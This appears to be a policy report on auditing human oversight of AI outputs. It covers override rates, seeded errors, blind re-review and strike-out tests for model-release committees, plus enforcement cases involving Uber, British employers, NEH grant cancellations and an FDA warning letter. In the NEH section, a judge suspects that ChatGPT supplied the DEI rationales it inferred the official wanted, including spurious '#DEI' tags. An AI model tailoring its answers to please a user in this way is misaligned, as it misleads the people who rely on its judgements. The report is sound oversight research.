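The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asks for much more human work. Under its policy, *AI/LLM use in evaluations*, evaluators should spend at least eight hours of their own time on a paper. After they submit an initial evaluation, the organisation aims to show them an AI evaluation of the same paper. They may then correct a misunderstanding, but must note the change. This process is close to the five-step review recommended for a release committee, though the policy is still evolving and doesn't include a way to verify the eight hours.

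The requirement would be hard to apply at a large conference. Evaluating each AAAI-26 paper once, for eight hours, would take almost 184,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 100 people. Conferences already spread such work across thousands of volunteers, but they would struggle to get several full days from each one.

| Venue | What a reviewer may not do | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
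| ICML, Policy A | Use a language model at all | Nothing |
| ICML, Policy B | Hand over the assessment | Help to explain papers and polish the review |
| ICLR 2026 | Use a model without disclosing it, or make false claims | Help with the review, for which the reviewer remains responsible |
| AAAI-26 pilot | The pilot governs the added AI review, not reviewers' own use | Write a separate review with no vote |
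| The Unjournal | Spend less than eight hours, or hide AI use | Check details, and comment after the initial evaluation |

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires reviewers to report their use of a language model and take responsibility for what it produces. Editors can then discount a review that depends too heavily on AI, but only if the reviewer is honest about using it. The Unjournal's approach gives editors more information, because they can compare the initial evaluation with the final one.

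### How much review each decision needs

Three differences between these decisions affect how much human review they need.

| Decision | Does an error surface later? | Can someone reverse it? | Who pays for delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code | Crashes usually do; security holes may not | Usually, but not deleted data or leaked secrets | The developer's team, often including the reviewer |
| Denying care | Mainly if the patient appeals | The insurer can repay money, but cannot restore missed treatment | The patient, if care has to wait |
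| Judging a paper | Sometimes, often years later | Authors can resubmit, and journals can retract | Authors wait, and reviewers give their own time |
| Releasing a model | Misuse may stay hidden | A company can withdraw a hosted model, but cannot recall published copies | The developer, which loses sales |

Routine code is the best candidate for sampling. If a change breaks something visible, users or monitoring software will probably report it, and an engineer can undo it. Sampling saves reviewers time, and the company learns from the mistakes that get through. But a change to the monitoring software itself could hide later faults, so a person should review every such change.

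Sampling works much less well for denials of care. A random check of 5% of denials would help an insurer estimate its error rate, but it would do nothing for a patient in the other 95% who is wrongly denied treatment. The insurer also saves money when a denial stands, so it has little reason to look for mistakes that patients don't report. Software can approve the easy cases, which leaves doctors more time to review proposed denials.

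A reviewer who loses time by reviewing carefully needs some protection from that loss. A developer whose own work is waiting will be tempted to approve a colleague's change quickly, and a volunteer with six papers to judge can save an evening by pasting in a model's answer. Stricter wording alone would not remove these reasons to hurry, but the organisation can count review as part of the developer's job or give the volunteer fewer papers.

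A model release is more like a denial of care than a routine code change. Its worst errors may not surface in time, and some cannot be undone. The company making the decision also benefits from a quick decision. But releases are rare enough for experts to review each one fully. Even if each release needed two expert-days for each of four severe risks, 12 releases a year would take 96 expert-days, less than half of one person's working year.

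## Testing whether reviewers follow the rule

Financial auditors have long had to judge whether a manager really reviewed a set of figures or only signed them. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, warned that a sign-off is "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. Finding no errors in the accounts doesn't show that it works either, because the figures may have been right before the manager looked, so auditors have to test the review directly.

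Under a non-sufficiency rule, ten releases without an incident don't prove that anyone reviewed them properly. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can tick every item without its overseers catching any mistakes. An experiment can measure what overseers catch, but it needs specialist staff, and the result may not apply in another setting. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest running experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. An auditor can likewise check the records first, then analyse the logs, and finally plant faults or withhold AI verdicts.

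### The record each approval must leave

| The record contains | The auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Each item of evidence the reviewer opened, and who or what selected it | Whether an AI system chose what she saw |
| When she filed her provisional judgement and when she first opened the AI output | Whether she judged first |
| Her reasons, citing particular transcripts, tests or incidents | Whether that evidence exists and supports her |
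| Her final judgement and an explanation of any change | Whether the AI output alone changed her mind |
| Who could have refused, and who could have overruled them | Whether a refusal would have stopped the approval |
| Every test and report that the organisation commissioned | Whether someone left out the unfavourable ones |

An employer in Colorado would need much of this to rebut the presumption that an AI output influenced its decision.

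The software should record when each reviewer files a provisional judgement and when they open the AI summary, and nobody who wants the approval should be able to edit those times. Suppose the biologist on the release committee filed her provisional judgement at 9:10 on Wednesday, but the access log shows she opened the AI summary at 16:40 on Tuesday. Her judgement may still be sound, but the auditor can't count it as formed before she saw the AI's result.

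The auditor should ignore reasons that people add later. Langer and colleagues warn that in hindsight an organisation could defend almost any form of oversight as the best possible.

### What the ICO and Oregon ask for

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has an audit toolkit for organisations that use AI on personal data. Under its *Human review* section, an organisation should log every override and the reasons for it, as well as review decisions and what the reviewer considered. It should also write a test plan with a sample size and target accuracy rate, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and have a way to re-review the work of a "rogue" reviewer.

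An auditor can't tell from these logs whether a reviewer thought about a case and agreed with the AI or copied its reasoning. The toolkit has no questions about when the reviewer formed her view or whether any of her evidence came from outside the AI output.

The toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping", in which someone gives the reviewer deliberately misleading information if she disagrees with the AI. Read literally, this tests whether she can defend an objection, but it would never test the reviewers an auditor should worry about most, those who always agree with the AI.

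Oregon asks for less under a procedure in force since 16 June 2026. When agencies propose a use of AI, they must include "human in the loop documentation" that sets out what people will review, who may review it and who gives final approval (State of Oregon, *Human in the loop documentation*, 2026). They need to log the reviews only "if deemed appropriate", and in many cases an ordinary step such as signing a document or closing a ticket is enough. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that "it's on me" if the output is wrong.

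This makes it clear who is responsible, but an auditor who finds a closed ticket can't tell whether anyone read the output. A reviewer can also sincerely accept responsibility for something she has barely checked. Oregon's worked example, however, is a low-risk internal use. The state plans to require more documents for higher-risk uses. The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) describes the specifications for those documents as "still in development".

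Oregon accepts sampling for repetitive work such as reading scanned text, but the UK regulator, the ICO, does not accept it for decisions with significant effects on people. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that ad hoc spot checks leave some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how a person was involved. An organisation that adopts Oregon's form of the rule for decisions with significant effects would therefore need to add a record of each review.

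### What the override rate can prove

The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate, and people often misread it. Suppose an AI suite passes 1,000 code changes and reviewers overturn six of them, or 0.6%. If 5% of the changes are faulty, there are 50 faulty ones, so the reviewers caught at most 6/50, or 12%. They caught fewer if any of the six was sound. In general:

highest possible catch rate = overrides ÷ (number the AI passed × share of those that are faulty)

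If only 0.5% of the changes are faulty, there are five faulty changes, and the same six overrides could include all of them. An auditor therefore can't draw a conclusion from a low override rate without knowing how often the AI is wrong.

Experts can estimate the fault rate by examining a random sample of the changes that the suite passed. If they find faults in 10 out of 200, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 9%. Even at 2.7%, 27 of the 1,000 changes would be faulty, and the reviewers could have caught no more than 22% of those. So a sample of 200 is enough to show that these reviewers miss most faults. The experts need much more time per change than the ordinary reviewers had, or they will miss the same faults.

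*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is true only if the reviewer has seen enough cases. A perfect reviewer who sees 200 changes has an 82% chance of finding nothing to override if the AI wrongly passes 0.1% of changes, but only about a one in 28,000 chance if it wrongly passes 5%.

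According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement is a reason for the auditor to check a reviewer's records, but it isn't a breach by itself.

A quota for overrides wouldn't ensure careful review, because reviewers can meet it without looking for faults. If they must overturn 5% of what the suite passes, a reviewer could reject 50 of the 1,000 changes at random. On average she would stop two or three faulty changes and hold up 47 or 48 sound ones, but her override rate would be the same as that of someone who found all 50 faults. If edits count as overrides, she could also meet the quota by renaming a variable in every twentieth change. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*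 (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

### Time spent and words copied

Review times can prove that someone did not read all the evidence. At 250 words a minute, 5,000 words of transcripts take 20 minutes to read, so a reviewer who opened them at 14:00 and approved at 14:04 had time to read only about a fifth. In an extreme case, reviewers at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

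A long review time is much weaker evidence than a short one, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. The auditor should use the median time, since one such file can distort the average. If a reviewer spends one minute on each of nine files and leaves a tenth open for ten hours, the average is about 61 minutes and the median is one. Comparing short files with long ones also helps. A reviewer who spends three minutes on both a two-page file and a 40-page file is probably not reading the long one. But the auditor should ask reviewers before drawing conclusions, because they may have done the work outside the software, as the biologist did when she questioned the model for two days.

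The wording of a reviewer's reasons can also show that she copied them from the AI. The auditor can split the reasons into every run of five consecutive words and count how many also appear in the AI's output. If 40 of 50 do, the reviewer almost certainly copied. Some overlap is innocent, because she and the AI may both quote the safety policy, so the auditor needs a baseline from reasons that people wrote before seeing any AI output. Comparing a reviewer's reasons across cases will also reveal stock sentences.

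Reviewers can defeat this test by rewording the AI's explanation, or by having another model reword it. Copied mistakes are harder to hide. If the number of test prompts is 2,000 in the file but 1,900 in both the AI summary and the review, the reviewer took the number from the summary, even if the wording is her own. The auditor can look for mistakes already in the summaries, or plant harmless ones and correct them before the final decision.

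### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second person judges the same evidence without knowing what the first reviewer or the AI decided. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a crime laboratory, introduced a similar check for firearms evidence, hiding the first analyst's findings from the second.

Suppose the suite passed 100 changes, and the first reviewers, who saw its verdicts, approved 97 of them. Second reviewers, who didn't see the verdicts, approved 85. The two groups disagreed on 14 changes, and in 13 of those the first reviewer approved and the second refused. If disagreements were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 audits.

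The first reviewers may have relied on the AI, or the second group may have been stricter. To rule out a difference in strictness, the auditor should decide at random who reviews first and who reviews blind. A further expert should then examine the 14 disputed changes, since at least one reviewer must be wrong about each. Reviewers can also both be wrong about changes they agree on.

Someone other than the reviewers' manager must choose the sample, which must cover each type of AI verdict separately. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that hiring managers read the applications that software had rated highly but only glanced at low-rated ones before rejecting them. An auditor who sampled only the successful applicants would have found only careful reviews. In a model release, the sample should draw most heavily on the answers that the AI judge passed.

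### Seeded errors

With seeded errors, the auditor knows the right answer in advance. Someone outside the review team writes faulty changes, confirms that the AI suite passes them, and puts them in the ordinary queue. That person keeps a list of the changes and blocks each one after the reviewer has decided, so that none goes live.

If reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63 to 84%. An organisation that requires 80% could not tell from this result whether its reviewers meet the standard.

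Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the miss rate. If reviewers miss a share *m* of faults, they catch all *n* seeded errors with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. At a 5% miss rate, they would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time, so a perfect score on 59 supports a miss rate under 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a miss rate under 1% requires a perfect score on 299. With one miss allowed, the 5% claim requires 93 seeded errors. The auditor must set the number of seeded errors beforehand and not keep adding cases until the result looks good.

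The result is also a check on the override rate. Reviewers who catch 75% of faults should have overturned about 37 of the 50 faulty changes in the earlier example, but they overturned only six. An auditor who reported only the 75% would have missed this gap. Perhaps the reviewers recognised the seeded errors and checked them more carefully, or the seeded errors were easier to spot than real ones. The experts may also have overestimated the number of real faults.

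An organisation can improve its score most simply by seeding easy errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors got past every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information from a paper. A set of seeded errors should therefore include omissions, such as a missing security check, because human reviewers may add the most by catching these.

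People miss omissions too, though perhaps no more often than other errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions at about the same rate as factual mistakes. At that rate, reviewers would catch only 15 to 20 of 60 seeded errors.

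Litvak did not measure false alarms, but an auditor should, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 60 seeded errors. To do so, the auditor can include matched cases without flaws, as Ghanem recommends. A reviewer who rejects 45 of 60 faulty changes but also 30 of 60 sound ones is much less useful than you would think from her catch rate alone.

Ghanem also proposes a ratio for finding out whether a checker shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code:

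ratio = checker's miss rate on the model's own faults ÷ checker's miss rate on independently seeded faults

If reviewers miss 50% of the faults in code that a model wrote but 25% of the faults that other people planted, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that they miss both kinds equally often. Because the ratio may change with the model, Ghanem wants organisations to measure it again after every update. He reports no experiment of his own, so his paper does not show what ratio to expect for human reviewers.

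### Published results from a crime laboratory

The most useful published results come from Houston's crime laboratory, which began adding mock cases to its ordinary work in 2015. Its quality staff submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. The laboratory completed 901 of them, and analysts recognised 51 of those as tests, or under 6%. Some analysts may have had suspicions they didn't report, but the low rate suggests that an organisation can hide tests from experts for years.

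The laboratory also published results for firearms examiners, who reached 570 conclusions in 51 blind cases from December 2015 to June 2021. None was unsatisfactory, but the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Some of the evidence may have been too poor to support a conclusion. Auditors should report "unsure" as a separate result, because a reviewer who can choose it freely will rarely be wrong.

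In a 2014 survey reported by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, 98% of forensic laboratories ran some kind of proficiency test but only 10% ran blind ones. Announced tests are much easier to organise, but Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind* points out that people behave differently when they know that someone is watching. In fairness to its reviewers, an organisation should tell them that it plants errors, but not when or where.

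Houston's analysts examined evidence themselves, so these results don't measure how well people check an AI. No frontier AI developer appears to have published a catch rate for the people who review its AI evaluations.

### Withholding the AI verdict

Reviewers may catch many errors and still give the AI's verdict more weight than they realise. The auditor can measure the verdict's influence by giving reviewers comparable files, showing the verdict on a random half, and comparing approval rates between the two halves.

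Suppose the AI suite has passed 400 code changes, of which 300 are sound and 100 contain seeded faults. The auditor randomly divides each kind into equal groups.

| Changes approved | Verdict withheld | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 140 of 150 (93%) | 146 of 150 (97%) |
| Faulty changes | 20 of 50 (40%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| All changes | 160 of 200 (80%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |

The verdict raised the approval rate by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19. A higher approval rate alone wouldn't prove harm, because a good verdict should make reviewers more willing to approve sound changes, but 18 of the 24 extra approvals were of faulty changes. Reviewers caught 60% of the faults without the verdict and 24% with it.

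Even if the approval rate had been the same in both groups, the auditor couldn't conclude that the reviewers judged for themselves, because they might approve everything whether or not they see a verdict. The test includes faulty changes to rule this out.

The test also can't show whether the AI was the primary basis for a particular approval, because it measures an average across many files. No particular fall in the catch rate separates influence from primary reliance. An organisation could reasonably decide in advance that if the rate falls by a large amount, say more than ten percentage points, reviewers must no longer see the AI's verdicts before they judge.

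Ghanem's related hypothesis, which he leaves for others to test, is that reviewers share more of a machine's mistakes if they see its verdict before recording their own. Agudo and colleagues came close to testing it in an experiment with criminal cases, where people judged more accurately if they had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment. But the participants were lay people in a single session, so an organisation would have to measure the effect on its own staff.

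An organisation that already collects provisional judgements can compare them with the final ones with little extra work. If reviewers refuse 30 changes and then approve 20 of them after seeing a favourable AI verdict, the auditor can examine those 20. Reviewers can defeat this check by entering "unsure" every time and waiting for the AI's verdict.

### Limits of experiments on real decisions

The withholding test is harder to justify when the files concern real people, because nobody knows beforehand whether the AI verdict will help or mislead their doctors. If an insurer hides a useful verdict, some patients may wrongly lose treatment. If the verdict is misleading, the patients whose doctors see it are worse off.

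Copies of closed cases are safer to use because the test decision affects nobody. The organisation still needs a lawful reason to reuse personal data, though, and a reviewer who knows that a case is closed may take less care. Fictitious cases avoid the privacy problem, but reviewing 60 of them at ten minutes each takes ten hours that doctors could have spent on real claims.

For live decisions, an insurer could withhold the AI's verdict only until the doctor has recorded a first view, then show it to her before she decides. This protects the patient better, but it measures the verdict's influence only on the first view.

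An AI developer has more freedom when testing code review, because it can hold every change in the test until another reviewer has checked it. The developer should never withhold an *unfavourable* verdict from the team that can stop a release.

Small effects also take many files to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 87% and 92%, the auditor needs almost 600 files in each group. A busy software company could collect that many within days, but a small hospital might never collect enough.

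### When there are only a few decisions a year

A release committee that meets four times a year makes too few decisions for these statistics. Suppose the auditor gives it a mock file with a serious hidden fault before each meeting, and the committee catches all four faults in a year. That result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 53%. The committee would need almost 15 years to review 59 mock files.

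The auditor can still measure the work that the committee relies on. If someone plants ten dangerous answers among the transcripts that experts read for each release, six releases give 60 seeded errors. To assess the decision itself, the auditor has to examine the reasoning behind it.

The American audit regulator faced the same difficulty with rare transactions such as mergers. It told auditors to test the controls on these too, and let them do so while examining the transaction itself. Its standards also describe a "walkthrough", in which the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish using the same documents and software as the staff. Inspectors found some walkthroughs inadequate because the auditors had done little more than confirm that nothing significant had changed. An auditor of model releases should likewise follow each severe risk from the first test to the vote, and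 repeat some of the checks.

The auditor can then reconstruct the case with the AI evidence struck out:

1. Copy the file as it stood at the vote.
2. Remove every AI evaluation, and everything that depends on one.
3. Sort what is left by severe risk.
4. Give it to two qualified people who took no part in the release and don't know the suite's result.
5. Ask each of them separately whether the remaining reasons would support approval for each risk.

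The second step takes the most care. In the release case, it might look like this:

| Item in the file | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The suite's result, 12 unacceptable answers in 2,000 | Strike out | An AI judge graded the answers |
| The one-page summary | Strike out | An AI system wrote it |
| An engineer's memo that the model is "well below the limit" | Strike out | He only restates the suite's result |
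| A security expert's favourable opinion | Strike out | She read only transcripts that the AI judge had picked |
| The biologist's report and transcripts | Keep | She chose the questions and read the answers |
| Staff reading of 300 random transcripts, with no forbidden answers | Keep | Chance picked the transcripts and people read them |

The file began with six items, four of them from people, and only two remain. The assessors have a detailed expert report on biological weapons, but only the random transcripts on attacks against computer networks. If 20 of the 300 transcripts concern networks, finding no problems in those 20 is weak evidence, and the assessors should find that the approval had no adequate ground for that risk.

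The release committee's clause requires the remaining reasons to be substantial, but they needn't justify the release on their own. The question for assessors in the fifth step should use the same standard, or the assessors will apply a stricter rule than the committee had to follow. If the two assessors disagree, the auditor should report both views.

People with no stake in the decision give the answer here, and they have to base it on evidence that others can read, whereas the assurance in *Loomis* came from the trial judge who made the decision.

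Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher would survive the strike-out in the second step, because it rested on staff opinions and on real tasks that the model had failed. The strike-out tests only where the evidence came from, so the assessors would still have to decide whether a survey of 16 people and an unpublished list of failures amounted to a substantial reason.

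A committee can game this test by collecting human reports that have no effect on its decision. It decides to approve a release after seeing a favourable suite result, then commissions an expert report so that the file still contains sufficient reasons after the strike-out. To detect this, the auditor should check whether the expert started work before the suite's result came in, and whether anyone had written down what finding would stop the release. The auditor should also ask for past cases in which an unfavourable human report delayed a release. If there have been several unfavourable reports and none caused a delay, the committee probably doesn't take them into account.

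The best time for a strike-out is between the vote and the release, when the assessors can't yet know how the model behaves in public and the developer can still act on their findings. If the strike-out leaves even one risk without an adequate ground, the developer should postpone wider access until someone has done the missing test.

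## How regulators and courts have enforced such rules

Regulators and courts usually examine an approval long after it took effect, so they have to work out the reasons for it from whatever records the organisation kept. The clearest cases so far concern job applicants, drivers, research grants and medicines.

### British employers who thought their software only advised

In March 2026 the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, published *Recruitment rewired*, its findings on employers that use software to sort job applicants. It draws on evidence from over 30 employers that agreed to talk to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The law firm Pannone Corporate gives the number as 37 in its note *Making automated decisions during recruitment*.

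Most of the employers said their tools only supported decisions. The software scored written applications, tests or interview answers, and hiring managers had to review the scores and choose candidates themselves. If managers had done this for every applicant, the British rules on solely automated decisions would not have applied.

The regulator reviewed the employers' hiring processes, privacy notices and data-protection risk assessments. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager trained to review everyone only glances at those marked red. The ICO counts the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person made each one. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel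 staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

The same hiring round can therefore contain both properly reviewed decisions and automated ones, and the average review time will hide the difference. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the software marks 1,000 of them green, and managers spend ten minutes on each green candidate and five seconds on each of the others. The average is about 65 seconds per applicant, even though 9,000 applicants got only five seconds each.

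The ICO also rejected the argument that a decision has human involvement because people designed or configured the scoring model. Those people did their work long before anyone applied, so they could not influence the decision about a particular applicant. By the same reasoning, if a developer's staff write the policy for an AI judge, that does not count as reviewing its grades.

British law allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, such as a way to contest the outcome. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers had not provided these safeguards because they didn't think they were making automated decisions, though many had ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection. They must now either provide the safeguards or review every candidate properly.

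The ICO did not name any employer or study what happened to the applicants, and it described the exercise as "not an audit or investigation". The findings are good evidence of how such reviews fail, but they don't show that any particular company broke the law. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the ICO took comments on draft guidance until 29 May 2026 and has made automated recruitment an enforcement priority.

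### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber cut off several drivers from its app for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued in court that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases. A Dutch district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the team's involvement was little more than symbolic.

Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The drivers had also had no chance to give the people who dismissed them any innocent explanation that Uber's data lacked. The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the drivers. A lower court later held that Uber had not fully complied and owed more than half a million euros in penalties.

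In a parallel case, the Court of Appeal ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions.

Uber could name a team and describe a procedure, but it could not show that the reviewers were able to judge the cases. A release committee should therefore record each reviewer's relevant expertise. If it writes only that "the safety team reviewed the transcripts", an outsider can't tell whether anyone on the team knew enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer.

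### How ChatGPT sorted humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled for them. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the government chose which grants to cancel.

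NEH staff first rated existing grants as low, medium, high or "not applicable" for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then took over. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications. Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to make the final lists.

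Asking whether something relates "at all" to a vague idea encourages a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation described that influence and ended with "#DEI", but did not connect the two. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, on the grounds that this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

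McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was supplying the reasons it inferred Fox wanted. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. Fox could have done so by also asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI and counting how often ChatGPT answered yes to both questions.

The government claimed that Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, had made the decisions. But emails and sworn testimony showed that DOGE staff had drafted the termination letters, typed his signature on them and sent them. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote that grants with no DEI component should continue, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

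### What the NEH ruling decided about AI

McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. None of these grounds is a rule about how far officials may rely on AI. Congress had given power over grants to the NEH's chair and none to DOGE, so Fox would have lacked authority even if he had carefully read every application himself.

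The government's reliance on ChatGPT mattered most to its defence that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that Judge McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". A commentary by the law firm Sidley, *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, explains that she found "not a scintilla of evidence" that staff had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons before using them. She also noted that there was no example of a person disagreeing with one of those reasons and acting differently. McDonald had disagreed with some, but he had no power to act on his disagreement.

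The lack of overrides was damning here because some answers in the file were plainly wrong. When lawyers showed McDonald some of these at his deposition, he agreed that they identified no DEI component.

The plaintiffs' claim closest to a non-sufficiency rule was that the government had acted arbitrarily by ending grants without considering each one. They brought it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give reasons for their actions. Judge McMahon did not decide this claim because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear it, and because winning it would have given the plaintiffs no additional relief.

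Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that the act forbids an agency to approve a language model's work without scrutiny. On their reading, an agency must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. The agency must also weigh the evidence itself. They point to a DOGE plan for repealing regulations that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, which comes to under 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

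Ascher and Lewis write about making regulations, not cancelling grants, and they call their analysis provisional. They leave open how the law would treat less extreme uses of AI, such as when an official studies the evidence for a day and then follows the model anyway.

The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had selected the grants. McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, and about 3,700 more documents followed, including the first evidence of keyword searches and ChatGPT. The plaintiffs might never have learned about ChatGPT if she had accepted the first set. A developer should likewise keep the prompts, model versions and full outputs behind each AI evaluation. If an auditor asks for these records and they are missing, the approval should count as unproven, because otherwise an organisation would gain by deleting them.

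The government had to withdraw its termination letters but did not have to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. It was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* shows that the plaintiffs filed their own appeal in August 2025. That appeal concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*, so it is unlikely to settle any question about ChatGPT.

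### The drug manufacturer that let AI write its procedures

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer. According to Health Law Advisor, a law-firm blog, the company told inspectors it used AI to write its product specifications, procedures and production records so that they would comply with FDA rules. It had apparently also relied on AI to find out what those rules were.

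The FDA treated the failure to review these documents as a violation of its manufacturing rules. It wrote that an authorised person from the company's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, has since said that an expert must review and clear the output before anyone acts on it, and that treating AI as a substitute for expert judgement is itself a violation.

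The evidence was unusually simple because the company had described its own practice to the inspectors. A warning letter is also only an allegation, and the company can respond to it.

Neither the letter nor Davis's statement, as the blog quotes them, says how much review is enough. A quality officer could skim a specification for two minutes or spend a day checking every figure in it. The blog suggests a standard that lets people review less as the tool proves more reliable. It warns that without such a standard, staff who fear blame will review everything at length.

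A sliding standard could tie the share of records people must review to how often the AI makes faults. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 records a year, reviewers catch 80% of the faulty records they read, and the company can tolerate five undetected faults a year. If 2% of the drafts are faulty, reviewers must read about 94% of all drafts. If only 0.6% are faulty, they need to read about 21%. But the FDA demanded review of *any* output, so a company that reviewed only a fifth of its records would be taking a legal risk, however good its tool. It would also need people to measure the fault rate, since an AI system's estimate of its own faults could be wrong in the same way as its drafts.

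The FDA's demand resembles a rule requiring a competent person's signature, and it doesn't require evidence from outside the AI. A quality officer at this company could have compared an AI-written procedure with an AI-written summary of the regulations and found that they matched. To check the procedure independently of the AI, she would have needed to read the regulations themselves.

### What the authorities could prove

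| Case | What the organisation claimed | What counted against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British employers | Managers reviewed the scores and chose | Managers skimmed low-scoring candidates | Employers must review everyone or add safeguards |
| Uber | Specialists examined each case | No proof of the reviewers' knowledge, and no hearing for drivers | An order to explain, then penalties for not complying |
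| NEH grants | The acting chairman decided | Emails, testimony, prompts and a signature he did not type | The government had to withdraw the terminations |
| Drug manufacturer | AI helped to produce compliant documents | Its own account to inspectors | A warning letter |

In all four cases, the authority found little or no real review. None involved a reviewer who had studied the other evidence and still gave the AI output the most weight. The cases therefore show that outsiders can establish something close to sole reliance, but not how to prove primary reliance. In the release case, the committee that read only the one-page summary resembles the organisations in those four cases, but the committee that also had the biologist's report does not, even if its members privately thought the suite mattered far more.

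Missing records counted heavily against these organisations. Uber could not document its reviewers' knowledge, the employers could not show how they prevented over-reliance, and the government had no example of a person correcting ChatGPT. Such gaps help an outsider only if the organisation has to prove that its review was real. Colorado's presumption would require employers to prove this, but the state cannot enforce its rules yet. New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers judge for themselves how much they rely on automated tools.

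None of the four authorities fined anyone for the over-reliance itself. Uber incurred penalties for failing to explain its decisions after a court had ordered it to.

### Audits of AI developers

New laws and pledges would bring outsiders into AI companies too. To enforce a rule against approving on evaluations alone, an auditor has to see why a committee accepted a risk. If the auditor may only confirm that a procedure exists, a committee that signed after reading only a summary will pass the audit.

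Illinois comes closest to requiring such an examination. Its law SB 315, in force since July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits for catastrophic risk assessments, starting in 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A risk assessment normally contains the developer's reasons, so an auditor could ask what supports each conclusion apart from AI evaluations. But an auditor who is short of time or reluctant to challenge the developer could confirm only that the assessment exists and that the right people signed it. The state should specify which kind of audit it expects before the first one takes place.

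An annual audit also comes late. If a developer spreads its releases evenly over the year, the average release will have been in use for six months when the auditor arrives.

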